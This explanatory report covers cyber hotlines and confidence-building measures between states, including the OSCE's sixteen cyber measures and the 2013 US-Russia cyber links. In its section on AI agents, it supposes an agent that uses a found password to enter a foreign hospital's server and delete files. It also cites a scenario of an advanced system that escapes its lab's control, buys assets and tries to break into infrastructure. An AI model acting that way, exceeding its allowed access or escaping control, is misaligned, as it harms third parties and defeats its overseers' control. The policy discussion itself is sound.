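# Cyber hotlines and confidence-building measures between states, and how they cope with AI incidents

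## What confidence-building measures and hotlines are for

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are voluntary, politically binding steps that states take to reduce the risk of misreading one another. A state that ignores one damages its reputation but breaks no treaty. Governments developed CBMs during the Cold War for armies and nuclear missiles, and have adapted them to computer networks over roughly the past fifteen years. The best known is the hotline, a standing, agreed line for urgent messages between named offices of two governments. Contact lists and consultation rules serve the same purpose among larger groups of states. The term "crisis channel" covers all of these.

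Suppose the computers that run a country's ports begin to fail during a quarrel with a neighbour. The neighbour or a criminal gang may have attacked them, a software update may have gone wrong, or an AI system given an unrelated task may have got into them and broken something. Ministers have to decide what to do before anyone knows the cause.

Something close to this happened to the United States in February 1998, when intruders got into at least 11 unclassified military systems as Washington was sending some 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced part of the traffic to a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq,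 according to *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* in The Irish Times. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), Hamre said that after a week officials were fairly convinced they were dealing with hackers, but could not be sure because the trail led overseas. The hunt took about three weeks and led to two 16-year-olds in California and an older teenager in Israel who had guided them.

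A call to Baghdad would probably have produced a denial, which American officials had little reason to trust. Detective work settled who was responsible. At most, a crisis channel could have given both governments a reason to wait for the findings.

Waiting matters because a wrong guess is dangerous when a state acts on it. If Washington had struck back at Iraqi networks, Baghdad would have seen an unprovoked attack and responded, and each side would have believed that the other had started it. In a December 1962 paper, which Miller (2020) discusses in *Nuclear Hotlines*, American diplomats wrote that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response."

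*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025), a study for the think tank interface, explains why computer networks make it easier to misjudge an incident. Attackers can plant foreign-language text or reuse another group's code so that investigators blame the wrong country (a false flag). Malware that spreads by itself can reach far beyond its target. Pre-positioning, or gaining access to infrastructure in peacetime to disrupt it later, is hard to tell from ordinary spying. Pleil adds an important qualification in a footnote: no false-flag operation has actually led to escalation. The case for cyber CBMs rests on near misses and on reasoning from nuclear crises.

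### From the Moscow line to Helsinki

The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed better communication between heads of government before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but Moscow would not separate the idea from a programme of general disarmament, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The crisis changed Moscow's position. Kennedy and Khrushchev had bargained through ordinary diplomatic channels, and their messages arrived hours late and sometimes contradicted each other. The United States proposed the link again in December 1962, this time as a stand-alone measure. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on August 30.

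The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) set up the link "for use in time of emergency" and required each government to keep its own end running and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. In a White House statement on the day of signing, Kennedy (1963) presented the agreement as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

The Washington-Moscow hotline connected teletype machines in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, not red telephones. The choice of text was deliberate, as the Arms Control Association explains in *Hotline Agreements* (2020). On a telephone, the leaders would have depended on rapid translation and might have said something unguarded. Writing gave them time to read carefully before responding. The designers therefore cut delivery from hours to minutes but kept the slower pace of written correspondence.

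The best-documented use of the hotline came in June 1967, when Israel fought its Arab neighbours and the superpowers backed opposite sides. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, report that two weeks later President Johnson praised the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, for opening the exchange and credited it with easing the situation. FAS also considers the episode proof of the hotline's value, because the Americans used it to explain their fleet's movements. Miller judges the record less favourably. Kosygin complained that Johnson's assurances about Israel did not match events, then threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet close to the Syrian coast. Neither side had used the line in the tense weeks before the war. Four years later,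 during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message expressly to keep up pressure on Moscow.

Miller concludes that a hotline's effect depends on what governments send through it. That seems right, but outsiders can't tell how often its calming use outweighs other uses, because neither government has published an official list of when the hotline was used.

In 1963 the two sides left open when they would use the link, and the Americans saw no need to specify the occasions in advance. In 1971 they partly reversed this with a separate agreement on nuclear accidents, which listed some of the circumstances that called for a message and provided for warnings of missile launches that the other side might misunderstand.

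A hotline helps once a crisis has begun. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which brought together 35 states from both blocs and from neutral countries, tried to prevent states from misreading each other's military activity before that point. In the *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975, its members agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, stating their purpose, area and expected dates and the size and type of forces involved. They also agreed to invite observers from other states, on terms set by the host. The scheme rested "upon a voluntary basis". Forty thousand soldiers near a border look like an invasion force, but much less so if their government announced the exercise three weeks ago and said when it would end. Once announcements become routine, neighbours also have reason to be suspicious of an unannounced exercise. Later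 negotiations lowered the threshold to 9,000 troops and lengthened the notice to 42 days.

### Four kinds of measure, and the trouble with verification

Pleil sorts CBMs into four kinds, following a scheme that Johan Jørgen Holst published in 1983.

| Kind | With armies | With computer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing | Exchange data on forces, budgets and doctrine | Exchange strategies, threat assessments and legal views |
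| Notification | Announce large troop movements; set up communication networks | Report incidents; name points of contact |
| Observation | Inspect territory, attend exercises, fly over bases | Almost nothing |
| Stabilization | Limit military activities and keep a balance of forces | Almost nothing |

Observation works for weapons that can be counted, such as tanks in a satellite photograph. Malware is hard to count because its owner can copy the file without limit and send it around the world in seconds. To inspect a cyber arsenal, a foreign team would need access to the host's own systems, and might learn of weaknesses that its government could use later. Pleil points out that states do let international inspectors into secure nuclear facilities, so intrusiveness alone need not rule out inspection. A more basic problem is a technique that security specialists call living off the land,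 in which attackers get in through a legitimate service and then use the administrative tools already on the victim's machines. Because these attackers depend on skill more than on files, an inspector who searched their offices might find very little.

Stabilization requires defining what to limit, and states have no clear definition of a cyberweapon. Most of the tools serve both attack and defence. A defender looking for systems to secure uses the same scanner as an intruder looking for a way in, and intelligence services use it too. Budgets are hardly more revealing, for the same reason, although Pleil thinks spending on staff and on contracts with offensive cyber firms might show trends when analysts combine it with other evidence.

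Between states, notification of cyber activity mostly means telling another state about an incident that has already happened. A military loses little by announcing an exercise in advance, but a government that announced a cyber operation would tell the target what to fix.

Russia began proposing a draft cyber treaty to the United Nations in the 1990s. *Confidence-building and international agreement in cybersecurity* argues that the treaty drafts of that period were unworkable because no state could have checked whether the others were complying. Governments have since adopted cyber confidence-building measures, which also lack a dedicated verification mechanism. Pleil suspects this reflects a lack of political will as well as a lack of method. The measures rely on states talking to each other instead. Under one measure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE),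 for instance, a state that suspects another can ask for an explanation, ask for the activity to stop, or ask for help, but it has no agreed way to check the answer.

### Who talks to whom

States talk at four levels, and the level decides which questions a call can settle.

Leaders have the most authority, and a message between them can commit a government within the hour. But Miller warns that it also bypasses the normal policy process and can leave most of the government and the military uninformed for a while. Militaries keep their own lines, mainly to stop ships and aircraft from colliding or shooting. South Korea and China opened such lines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but the Arms Control Association says they have reportedly used them only a handful of times, and never to rehearse a crisis. Diplomats speak for government policy more calmly, and India and Pakistan arranged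 a telephone line for this purpose in 2004 between the most senior officials of their foreign ministries. Washington and Moscow also keep routine messages off the leaders' line. Since 1988, their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have exchanged the notifications that arms control agreements require.

Technical teams form the fourth level. Most countries have a national computer emergency response team (CERT), whose specialists handle security incidents. Such a team can often find out whether a machine on its territory is taking part in an attack, and can help get it disconnected. The specialists may not know whether their government ordered the attack, and a foreign government would be unlikely to rely on their word. In 1998, people like Harvard's computer staff, who gave system records to the FBI on February 13, held much of the useful evidence. The officials who worried about Iraq were near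 the top of the Pentagon, and neither group could have settled the matter without the other.

### The steps of a crisis exchange

Whatever the level, an exchange between two governments in a cyber crisis goes through five steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Somebody notices an event and recognises it as serious. A briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that covered the 1998 intrusions listed, among the country's weaknesses, how little ability it had to detect or assess cyber attacks.
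2. Officials choose whom to ask. This already requires a guess at attribution, meaning a view of who carried out the operation. The trail in 1998 pointed to the Emirates and Iraq, and both would have been the wrong address.
3. They clear a message and send it. Clearing can take longer than sending: when North Korea challenged the sea boundary in December 1973, American policymakers debated whether the line between Seoul and Pyongyang should come into play at all.
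4. The other side answers, or does not. North Korea left the South's calls unanswered from February 2016 until January 2018.
5. Both governments act on what they have heard, by standing down, investigating, helping, or, as Johnson did in 1967, moving a fleet.

On October 26, 1962, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter that hinted at a way out of the Cuban crisis. A messenger brought it to the American embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Translating it, sending it to the State Department and delivering it then took more than eleven hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The embassy's telegram is marked 7 p.m., which suggests that much of the delay came after the translators had started producing text.

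The hotline removed most of that delay, which belongs to the third step, but it did not help with the other steps. Officials still had to notice the event, choose whom to contact, agree on wording and decide whether to believe the reply. The same Joint Chiefs briefing described the national decision-making structure as "unresponsive to speed of attacks", a problem that a faster connection would not have fixed.

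### AI agents and AI incidents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. For example, an agent asked to find out why a company's website is slow may read the code, rewrite the faulty part, test it and put the new version online. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's action or misuse causes harm or nearly does. Diplomats are concerned with incidents that cross a border through computer networks. Such an incident would occur if the agent, while looking for the fault, used a password it had found to enter a foreign hospital's server and deleted files there.

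This would look like an attack to the hospital, and the hospital's government might well ask the other government whether it was responsible. A government whose citizens run thousands of agents may not know, just as the Israeli government might not have known in 1998 if Washington had asked it about a teenager. To answer, that government would first have to find the company, and the company would have to read its own logs.

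Interest in using the Cold War tools for AI predates most of the practical experience. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, covers both crisis hotlines and incident sharing. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) takes the 1963 and 1971 agreements as models. Ruhl imagines China learning that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of an advanced system, which is buying assets on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and writes that Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to work together. Sending a message on the original hotline took a few minutes, and staff at the other end then had to decode and translate it before any leader could read it.

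## The OSCE's sixteen cyber measures

The OSCE grew out of the conference that produced the Helsinki Final Act. Its 57 participating states stretch from North America through Europe to Central Asia and include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. In 2013 the OSCE became the first regional organisation to adopt confidence-building measures for computer networks. Bodies in Asia, the Americas and Africa followed, and the United Nations set up a global contact directory.

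The OSCE decides by consensus, so the United States, Russia and Ukraine each had to accept every line of the measures' text. A working group began drafting in 2012. Delegates disagreed even about what to call the subject, and settled on "cyber/ICT security" (ICT stands for information and communication technologies).

### Two agreements, before and after Crimea

The states adopted the first eleven measures on December 3, 2013, as Decision 1106 of the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular decision-making body. Ukraine held the chair, and the council met in Kyiv, less than three months before Russian forces began to seize Crimea. According to the journal of the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2013), the session lasted ten minutes, because the delegations had negotiated beforehand. Russia attached a statement saying that, in carrying out the decision, it would be guided by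 non-interference in the internal affairs of states and by their sovereign right to govern the internet "in their national information space".

The working group kept negotiating, and on March 10, 2016 the council adopted five more measures in Decision 1202. The United States chaired the group by then. The journal of the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) records that Ukraine raised Russia's "ongoing aggression" under a later item on the same day's agenda. Russia's delegation said the new agreement confirmed that states could reach consensus on information security "regardless of the political situation". Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the German foreign minister who chaired the OSCE that year, made much the same point in the OSCE's press release (2016).

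The Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) also welcomed the text as consistent with Russia's own approach, notably in keeping the measures voluntary and giving states the key role in protecting infrastructure. The 2016 agreement may show that enemies can still cooperate on cyber security, or that the measures required too little for any state to refuse them.

In 2017 the governments decided to add no new measures for the time being and to work on the ones they had. Since 2018, individual states have volunteered to "adopt" a measure, which means working out how all the states could put it into practice. Pleil counts 26 adopters across eleven of the sixteen measures.

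### What the states agreed to do

Pleil's study used documents and expert interviews to find out what states do under each measure. It rates each measure as widely implemented, implemented but not widely, or not implemented, and leaves the rating open where there is too little information. The table uses one of the study's groupings.

| Function | Measures | What states agreed to do | Pleil's rating |
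|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1, 7, 9 | Share views of threats, national strategies and lists of terms | 7 widely; 9 widely for its first stage; 1 not widely |
| Resilience | 2, 4, 6 | Help national agencies cooperate, report on keeping the internet open and secure, and have laws that allow quick exchanges about cybercrime | 6 widely; 4 not widely; too little data on 2 |
| Crisis communication | 3, 8, 10, 13 | Consult, name contacts, use OSCE channels and prepare officials to use protected ones | All widely |
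| Practical cooperation | 5, 11, 12 | Use the OSCE as a forum, meet at least three times a year and hold workshops | 5 and 11 widely; 12 not widely |
| Work with companies and infrastructure operators | 14, 15, 16 | Form partnerships, protect critical infrastructure and encourage responsible reporting of software flaws | 14 and 15 widely; 16 not widely |

Fourteen of the sixteen measures contain the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily". Some also let each state decide how much to share. The firmest wording concerns meetings and contact details, which are easy to supply and check.

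### Measure 3: asking a state under suspicion

Measure 3 commits states to hold consultations, "on a voluntary basis and at the appropriate level", to reduce the risk of misperception and of political or military tension. It is meant for a government that has found a serious intrusion and suspects another OSCE state on limited evidence. Germany and Switzerland adopted the measure and led the work on procedures for making the request. Combined with the other three crisis measures, it gives roughly this sequence:

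1. The victim's technical team works out what happened, and the government judges how serious it is.
2. Officials look up the suspected state's contacts in the directory that measure 8 created.
3. They fill in one of nine standard forms, which cover incident reports, requests for information, expressions of concern and requests for consultations.
4. They send the form over the OSCE Communications Network, which the OSCE describes as a secure state-to-state channel. It also serves the organisation's military agreements, and the states opened it to cyber matters in 2017.
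5. The two governments talk in private, and the one that asked decides whether the answer changes its view.

A state that enquires privately instead of making a public accusation need not reveal how it detected the intruder, and it can drop a mistaken suspicion without embarrassment. None of the sixteen measures mentions AI, though a separate proposal would extend the OSCE's military transparency rules to it. Measure 3 would still cover an intrusion by an AI agent, whether or not a government ordered it, because the measure applies to any tension that "may stem from the use of ICTs".

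The weak point is that Decision 1106 sets no deadline for a reply and does not oblige the suspected state to take part in consultations. The OSCE's experience with armies is discouraging. Its Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency, lets a state ask for consultations about unusual military activity. In April 2014, during the build-up of Russian troops near Ukraine, Russia circulated a notice refusing to take part in such consultations, according to an American statement in Scoop's *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*. A government would probably find it even easier to refuse consultations about malware, which is harder to observe than troops that satellites can see.

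Pleil reports that no state had used measure 3 in a real case as of December 2025. Governments rehearsed it in tabletop exercises in 2024 and 2025, and the second exercise also included the contacts, the network and the standard forms. Pleil writes that all the participants in the 2024 exercise engaged constructively but does not name them, so it is unclear whether Russia took part.

### Measure 8: knowing whom to call

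Under measure 8, each state "will nominate a contact point". It also agrees to supply details of the national bodies that handle incidents, update its entry every year and report any change within thirty days. The measure also calls for rapid communication at policy level, so that a concern can reach the people responsible for national security.

Most states name two kinds of contact. The policy contact usually works in the foreign ministry and can speak for the government, but can't read a server log. The technical contact usually works in the national CERT and has the opposite strengths. A crisis like the American one of 1998 needs both, and the directory lists them side by side. The OSCE Secretariat keeps the directory on a password-protected site. The OSCE (2022) told a UN working group that the closed site gives people the confidence to leave their personal contact details there.

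By 2020, 56 of the 57 states had named at least one contact, up from 60 per cent of states in 2015. Either kind of contact counts, so the total does not show how many states have both.

Because contact details go out of date, the Secretariat has tested the list since November 2016 with communication checks, usually twice a year. The simplest checks give contacts 24 hours to confirm that their details are correct. In harder ones, contacts receive a fictional cross-border incident and have 48 hours to deal with it, using the online platform and the standard forms. Some scenarios require contacts in different countries to work together. The checks also encourage coordination within each country, since a diplomat may have to find the right engineer before answering.

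The Secretariat reports the results to the participating states in anonymised form. No response rates are public. Pleil writes only that the response is good overall, which could mean anything from a clear majority to nearly all states. A government in a crisis needs to know whether one particular rival answers, which is more useful than an average, but neither participating states nor outsiders can learn this from the anonymised reports. Answering a test from Vienna also doesn't show that a state would answer an accusation from an adversary.

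Attendance at the annual meeting of contacts is another rough measure of interest. The Secretariat has held these meetings since 2019 so that people who may have to call each other have already met. The OSCE counted 86 contacts from 51 states in June 2024, 69 experts from 41 states in June 2025, and 63 representatives from 41 states in June 2026. The share of OSCE states represented fell from about nine in ten in 2024 to about seven in ten in 2025 and stayed there in 2026.

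The organisation has not explained the drop. The United States helped to pay for the 2024 meeting, was not among the listed funders in 2025 and was listed again in 2026, but attendance did not recover. Some delegations may have stayed away to save on travel. The published accounts do not list which states attended, so they can't show whether the absentees were rivals of those present or small countries with one overworked official.

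At the 2024 meeting Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE's cyber security officer, called the network a living community, "not simply a virtual phonebook". The OSCE's own project page, *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, is more reserved and describes a network with "significant untapped potential". The project aims to turn a directory into an active community. It began in 2019 and runs to the end of 2026.

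### Ranking the seriousness of an incident

Measure 15, which deals mainly with critical infrastructure, encourages states to classify incidents by "scale and seriousness". If the sender has ranked an incident on a scale that the recipient understands, the recipient can more easily decide whether to wake a minister at night.

The text calls for "voluntary national arrangements", and the OSCE has not adopted a single scale for all its members. It has tried to spread the practice and make the national versions easier to compare. In 2020, France surveyed the participating states about their needs. From 2021, France and Germany funded a project that gave tailored help to Uzbekistan, Moldova and Ukraine. The Secretariat published a report on existing practice in 2022 and a step-by-step handbook in 2025. By then, 35 of the 57 states had a classification system or were developing one.

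Much of that total has little to do with the OSCE. As Pleil notes, a European Union directive on network security led almost all EU members to set up such systems, and the United States and Britain have their own frameworks. A government that receives a foreign report of a "severe" incident still has to find out what the sender means by "severe".

Measure 9, on terminology, ran into the same difficulty. States originally hoped to agree on a common glossary. Serbia led the work, and a team of students collected more than 1,800 terms from 225 national documents. The public database now has over 2,000, each with the meaning a particular state gives it. The states no longer aim for common definitions, because the terms themselves reflect political differences. Severity scales should be easier to align than vocabularies, because states can count power outages or closed hospital wards without settling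 who was to blame. This would be useful for AI incidents, where the harm may be clear for days before anyone knows whose system caused it.

### What happened when relations broke down

States have used the contact network for real incidents. The Czech Republic sent warnings through it during the COVID-19 pandemic about malicious activity against hospitals. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident. Germany began to share reports of major incidents more actively in May 2022, citing heightened tensions in the region. It later shared a report of the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, which runs computer services for towns in North Rhine-Westphalia.

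All the known cases come from governments that chose to talk about them. In March 2024 the Secretariat official who manages the network welcomed an account by Kazakhstan and France of how they had used it to reach another participating state. The official added that the network's manager is usually not told about exchanges between contacts (OSCE, 2024), so there may have been many more, including some between adversaries.

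No public record shows that Russia, Ukraine or the United States used the contact network to question one another about cyber operations connected to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They also held no consultations under measure 3, if Pleil is right that nobody has ever used it. The lack of a public record is weaker evidence that the contact network went unused, because a successful private exchange would leave no public trace.

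Russia did air its complaints in the open council. In a statement of June 16, 2022, the Russian Federation (2022) blamed the United States and its allies for blocking progress towards international legal rules. It alleged that over 65,000 "home-grown hackers", based in Ukraine, the United States and several other countries, regularly joined in attacks that flood Russian websites with traffic. It also claimed that most of the attacks on Russia during earlier events, such as the 2018 football World Cup, had come from American territory. Measure 3 was written for matters such as an allegation that volunteers in a named country are attacking another state's networks. Russia made its allegation in a speech instead, which suggests that it was more interested in publicity than in a reply.

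Denmark told a UN meeting in 2022 that Russia's aggression, including its malicious cyber operations, ran directly counter to confidence-building. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, judges that Russia and Belarus have severely undermined the OSCE's role in crisis management and confidence-building as a whole. The cyber work has still continued, and the working group met again on June 2, 2026, with observers from four Asian and Pacific countries (OSCE, 2026).

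### Do the measures keep rivals talking?

Supporters of the measures emphasize who takes part. In the Helsinki Commission's *Building Cyber Confidence Between Adversaries* (2017), the transcript of a briefing in Washington, the opening speaker calls it crucial that the agreements include both the United States and Russia. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, argues that the OSCE still maintains channels between adversaries amid heightened tension, but concedes that the organization has become less able to act decisively in a crisis. A group of friendly states could exchange more information, but it would not help a government that needed to reach Moscow.

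*Building Confidence in the Cybersphere* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, argues that voluntary agreements are worth little unless states carry them out. It attributes the lack of progress to vague language, national security worries, privacy concerns and difficult relations between governments and companies. States are especially reluctant, it says, to share threat information early and to help identify perpetrators, and a crisis exchange depends on both.

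The OSCE's ten-year anniversary booklet puts implementation at 98 per cent, up from 61 per cent in 2015. But a state counts towards that total if it carries out at least one of the sixteen measures, and Pleil thinks that one is most probably the naming of a contact. If so, the 98 per cent figure just counts the 56 states on the contact list again.

Pleil's study offers a better test because it separates explicit from implicit implementation. Implementation is explicit when a state acts because of the measure, for instance by nominating a contact, and implicit when a state acts for its own reasons but happens to serve the measure's purpose. The distinction matters for measure 6, on cybercrime laws. Pleil rates it as widely implemented, largely because 85 per cent of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. That treaty entered into force in 2004, nine years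 before measure 6 existed, and Pleil acknowledges that states did not pass cybercrime laws for the sake of the measure.

Eleven of the sixteen measures earn the top rating, counting the first stage of the glossary. Measures 6, 14 and 15 earn it largely through implicit activity. Measure 3 is a consultation rule that no one has invoked. It earns the rating through procedures and exercises, and "widely implemented" is a generous description of it. The other seven provide meetings, documents, contact details and a messaging network, most of which would not exist without the decisions of 2013 and 2016. But only some states regularly exchange information over the Communications Network, and use of the online library, which held more than 200 national documents in 2019, has declined somewhat.

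Pleil would object to judging the measures by such outputs, since dialogue is part of their purpose and trust builds slowly. The objection has some merit, because diplomats who have met in Vienna several times a year may read each other's messages more accurately, which no statistic would capture. But the argument is hard to test, and it applies best to governments already inclined to cooperate. For Russia and the West, the evidence supports only the claim that the two sides agreed on the texts and that the contact list and meetings survived the invasion. It is still unknown whether either side would use them to ask about an attack and believe the reply.

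## The US–Russia cyber hotline of 2013 and other lines between rivals

The United States and Russia also set up their own cyber links outside the OSCE, and have used one in a serious dispute. Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the links on June 17, 2013, at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland, less than six months before the OSCE adopted its first eleven measures. They also created a working group of officials that was to meet twice a year.

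As in Vienna, the negotiators had to agree on what to call the subject. American officials usually spoke of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of systems and data. Russian officials preferred "international information security", which also covers what people publish online. The two sides settled on threats "to or in the use of" information technology. According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), an account of the talks by the Moscow think tank PIR Center, the Americans contributed "to" and the Russians "in the use of". The difference mattered in 2016, when Washington complained of an operation that involved both breaking into computers and publishing their contents.

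### Who sits at each end

The package had three links, which the administration described in a fact sheet, the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

| Link | American end | Russian end | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security | Russia's counterpart team | Regular technical details of malware that seems to come from the other country |
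| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | State Department | Ministry of Defense | Formal inquiries about incidents of national concern |
| Secure voice line | The White House's Cybersecurity Coordinator | The Deputy Secretary of Russia's Security Council | Conversations to manage a crisis |

Suppose an American power company finds malware that sends data to a server in Novosibirsk. US-CERT would pass the server's address and a description of the malware to the Russian team, which could have the server disconnected. If the malware seemed designed to shut down turbines, the State Department could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to formally ask the Russian authorities what they knew. If the turbines stopped, the two governments could use the voice line, which was meant for managing "potentially dangerous situations", according to the presidents' joint statement (White House, 2013).

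The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers suited formal inquiries because they already existed and were always staffed. Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to create them and opened them the following April. At first the staff sent encrypted faxes, with the keys on floppy disks. They switched to encrypted email in late 1995, with a chat channel for coordination, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the specialist blog Electrospaces. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians run the American centre. They relay inquiries and leave investigations to other agencies.

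The Russian centre and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, both belong to the Defense Ministry, so an inquiry about a GRU operation would go to the ministry responsible for it. The voice line had a different weakness, because it connected the holders of two specific posts, and the White House abolished the American post in 2018.

The working group first met in Washington on November 21 and 22, 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting*. A second meeting was planned in Russia but never took place, as the Obama administration froze the commission the group belonged to after the conflict over Ukraine began. The link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers stayed open, but the officials responsible for cyber policy no longer met regularly.

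### The messages of October 2016

By the autumn of 2016, American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Russian government was responsible for the theft of emails from American political organisations. Someone was also scanning election systems in several states for weaknesses. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* gives the fullest public account of what Washington told Moscow, although parts of it are redacted.

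The cyber link came late in a series of warnings. John Brennan, the CIA director, had confronted the head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), who denied the charge and promised to tell Putin. In September, Obama warned Putin in person at a summit in China, with only interpreters present, and deliberately left the consequences vague. Putin denied everything. On October 7, Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message more specific about the economic cost. The ambassador returned about a week later with an answer that Rice called "denial and obfuscation". Rice also noticed that Putin had mentioned that Russia was a nuclear power.

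On October 31, eight days before the election, the United States sent Russia another message, this time through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. It went by email, although newspapers called the link the "red phone". NBC Philadelphia, citing a senior official, quoted part of the message: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The United States also said it would hold Russia to those standards.

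The Senate committee found that the first message also referred to the scanning of election systems and to a public statement that American agencies had issued on October 7. Washington later sent technical details of the activity. The two sides exchanged eight messages, four each, but only three were substantive. The others may have been little more than acknowledgements. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and replied that Russia had been a victim of some of it too.

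In the October 7 statement, the American agencies were confident that the Russian government had directed the email thefts. They said that most of the scanning came from servers operated by a Russian company, but that they could not yet attribute it to the government. The link was built for problems like the scanning, where Washington knew where the traffic came from but not who was behind it. Russian investigators could have asked the company for its customer's name. If they did, nothing in the committee's summary of the reply suggests that they shared the result.

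Washington could have telephoned the Russian foreign or defence ministry on secure lines, or used the leaders' hotline. The Electrospaces post suggests that officials wanted a written message and thought the leaders' hotline too dramatic. Rice told the committee that Russia often objected that American complaints had not come through the standard official channels, and that using this one answered the objection without escalating the dispute. Another official, in a Washington Post account quoted by Lawfare, said that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging". The White House considered that Obama had already delivered the warning in September.

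### Did the warning work?

Rice told the Senate committee that officials saw no sign of further hacking or falsified information before the election. She thought that when Obama spoke to Putin, Russia already had the emails that WikiLeaks published in October. Avril Haines, her deputy, thought Obama's warning had deterred Moscow from manipulating the vote itself.

The committee, which had more information by the time it reported, was less positive, concluding that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity". GRU hackers looked for weaknesses on county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October. Days before the election, they sent more than 100 deceptive emails carrying malware to election officials in Florida. Haines could still be right about the vote, since no evidence has emerged that Russia changed any ballots. But Moscow had received several warnings by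 October 31, so nobody can say how much difference the last one made.

A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it set no clear limit and threatened no particular consequence. Obama's advisers had discussed punishing Russia before the election and decided against it, partly because they feared provoking more interference. A government in that position was likely to send a vague warning. The expulsions and sanctions came on December 29, after the election.

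The official's complaint also raised the problem that a government will write its replies for the press if it expects them to be published there. The Washington Post had described the warning a week after the election, and in December NBC published some of its wording. emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of "Red Phone" Call* expressed alarm that an official would discuss such a message with reporters at all. Its title also says that Russia then cut back its communications with the United States, though the timing does not show that the leak was the cause.

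The press also reported that the Obama administration had never used the cyber line before. As the Electrospaces post points out, this may mean only that the president had never sent a message over it. If nobody had, the two countries had gone more than three years without a formal inquiry about a cyber incident.

### Talks about ransomware

Donald Trump and Putin tried to revive the working group at a summit in Hamburg in July 2017. Trump wrote on Twitter about an "impenetrable Cyber Security unit", members of Congress objected, and he dropped the idea within days.

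In September 2020 Putin made a broader offer of regular high-level talks, continued use of all three links of 2013, and mutual guarantees against interference in elections. He also proposed an agreement on preventing incidents in computer networks, modelled on a 1972 agreement for warships and aircraft at sea. PIR Center finds no public evidence that the two governments ever seriously considered the agreement on computer networks. Washington rejected the election guarantees because it wanted Russia to admit to the 2016 interference first, and because it didn't think anyone could verify the guarantees.

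The two governments took up the narrower subject of ransomware, which criminals use to encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel supplier, and American officials believed they had traced the attack to Russia. Informal consultations had already started when Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva in June. Biden asked Putin to act against the gangs and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack.

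Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, led the American team in the expert talks that followed, and Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the Russian team. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, soon said there had been three formal rounds and one further contact, according to Levant News' *Russia and US launch cybersecurity dialogue with three rounds already held*. By September the two countries had revived a 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal cases, which they had hardly used for years. Russian investigators began to receive American evidence, and the two countries' emergency response teams resumed their exchanges.

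In January 2022 the FSB arrested several members of REvil, one of the best-known ransomware gangs. The agency said it had acted on an American request that identified the group's leader. The White House said it was "pleased with these initial actions". Of all the public episodes between the two countries, this one comes closest to completing the steps of a crisis exchange. The Americans identified suspects, chose whom to ask and sent evidence, and the Russians responded with arrests.

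### Two accounts of the break

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and the talks ended within weeks. In April, Khramov said Washington had unilaterally closed the channel after Russia proposed joint measures to protect critical infrastructure, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. Oleg Syromolotov, a deputy foreign minister, told TASS that the Americans had ended the dialogue in March without explanation.

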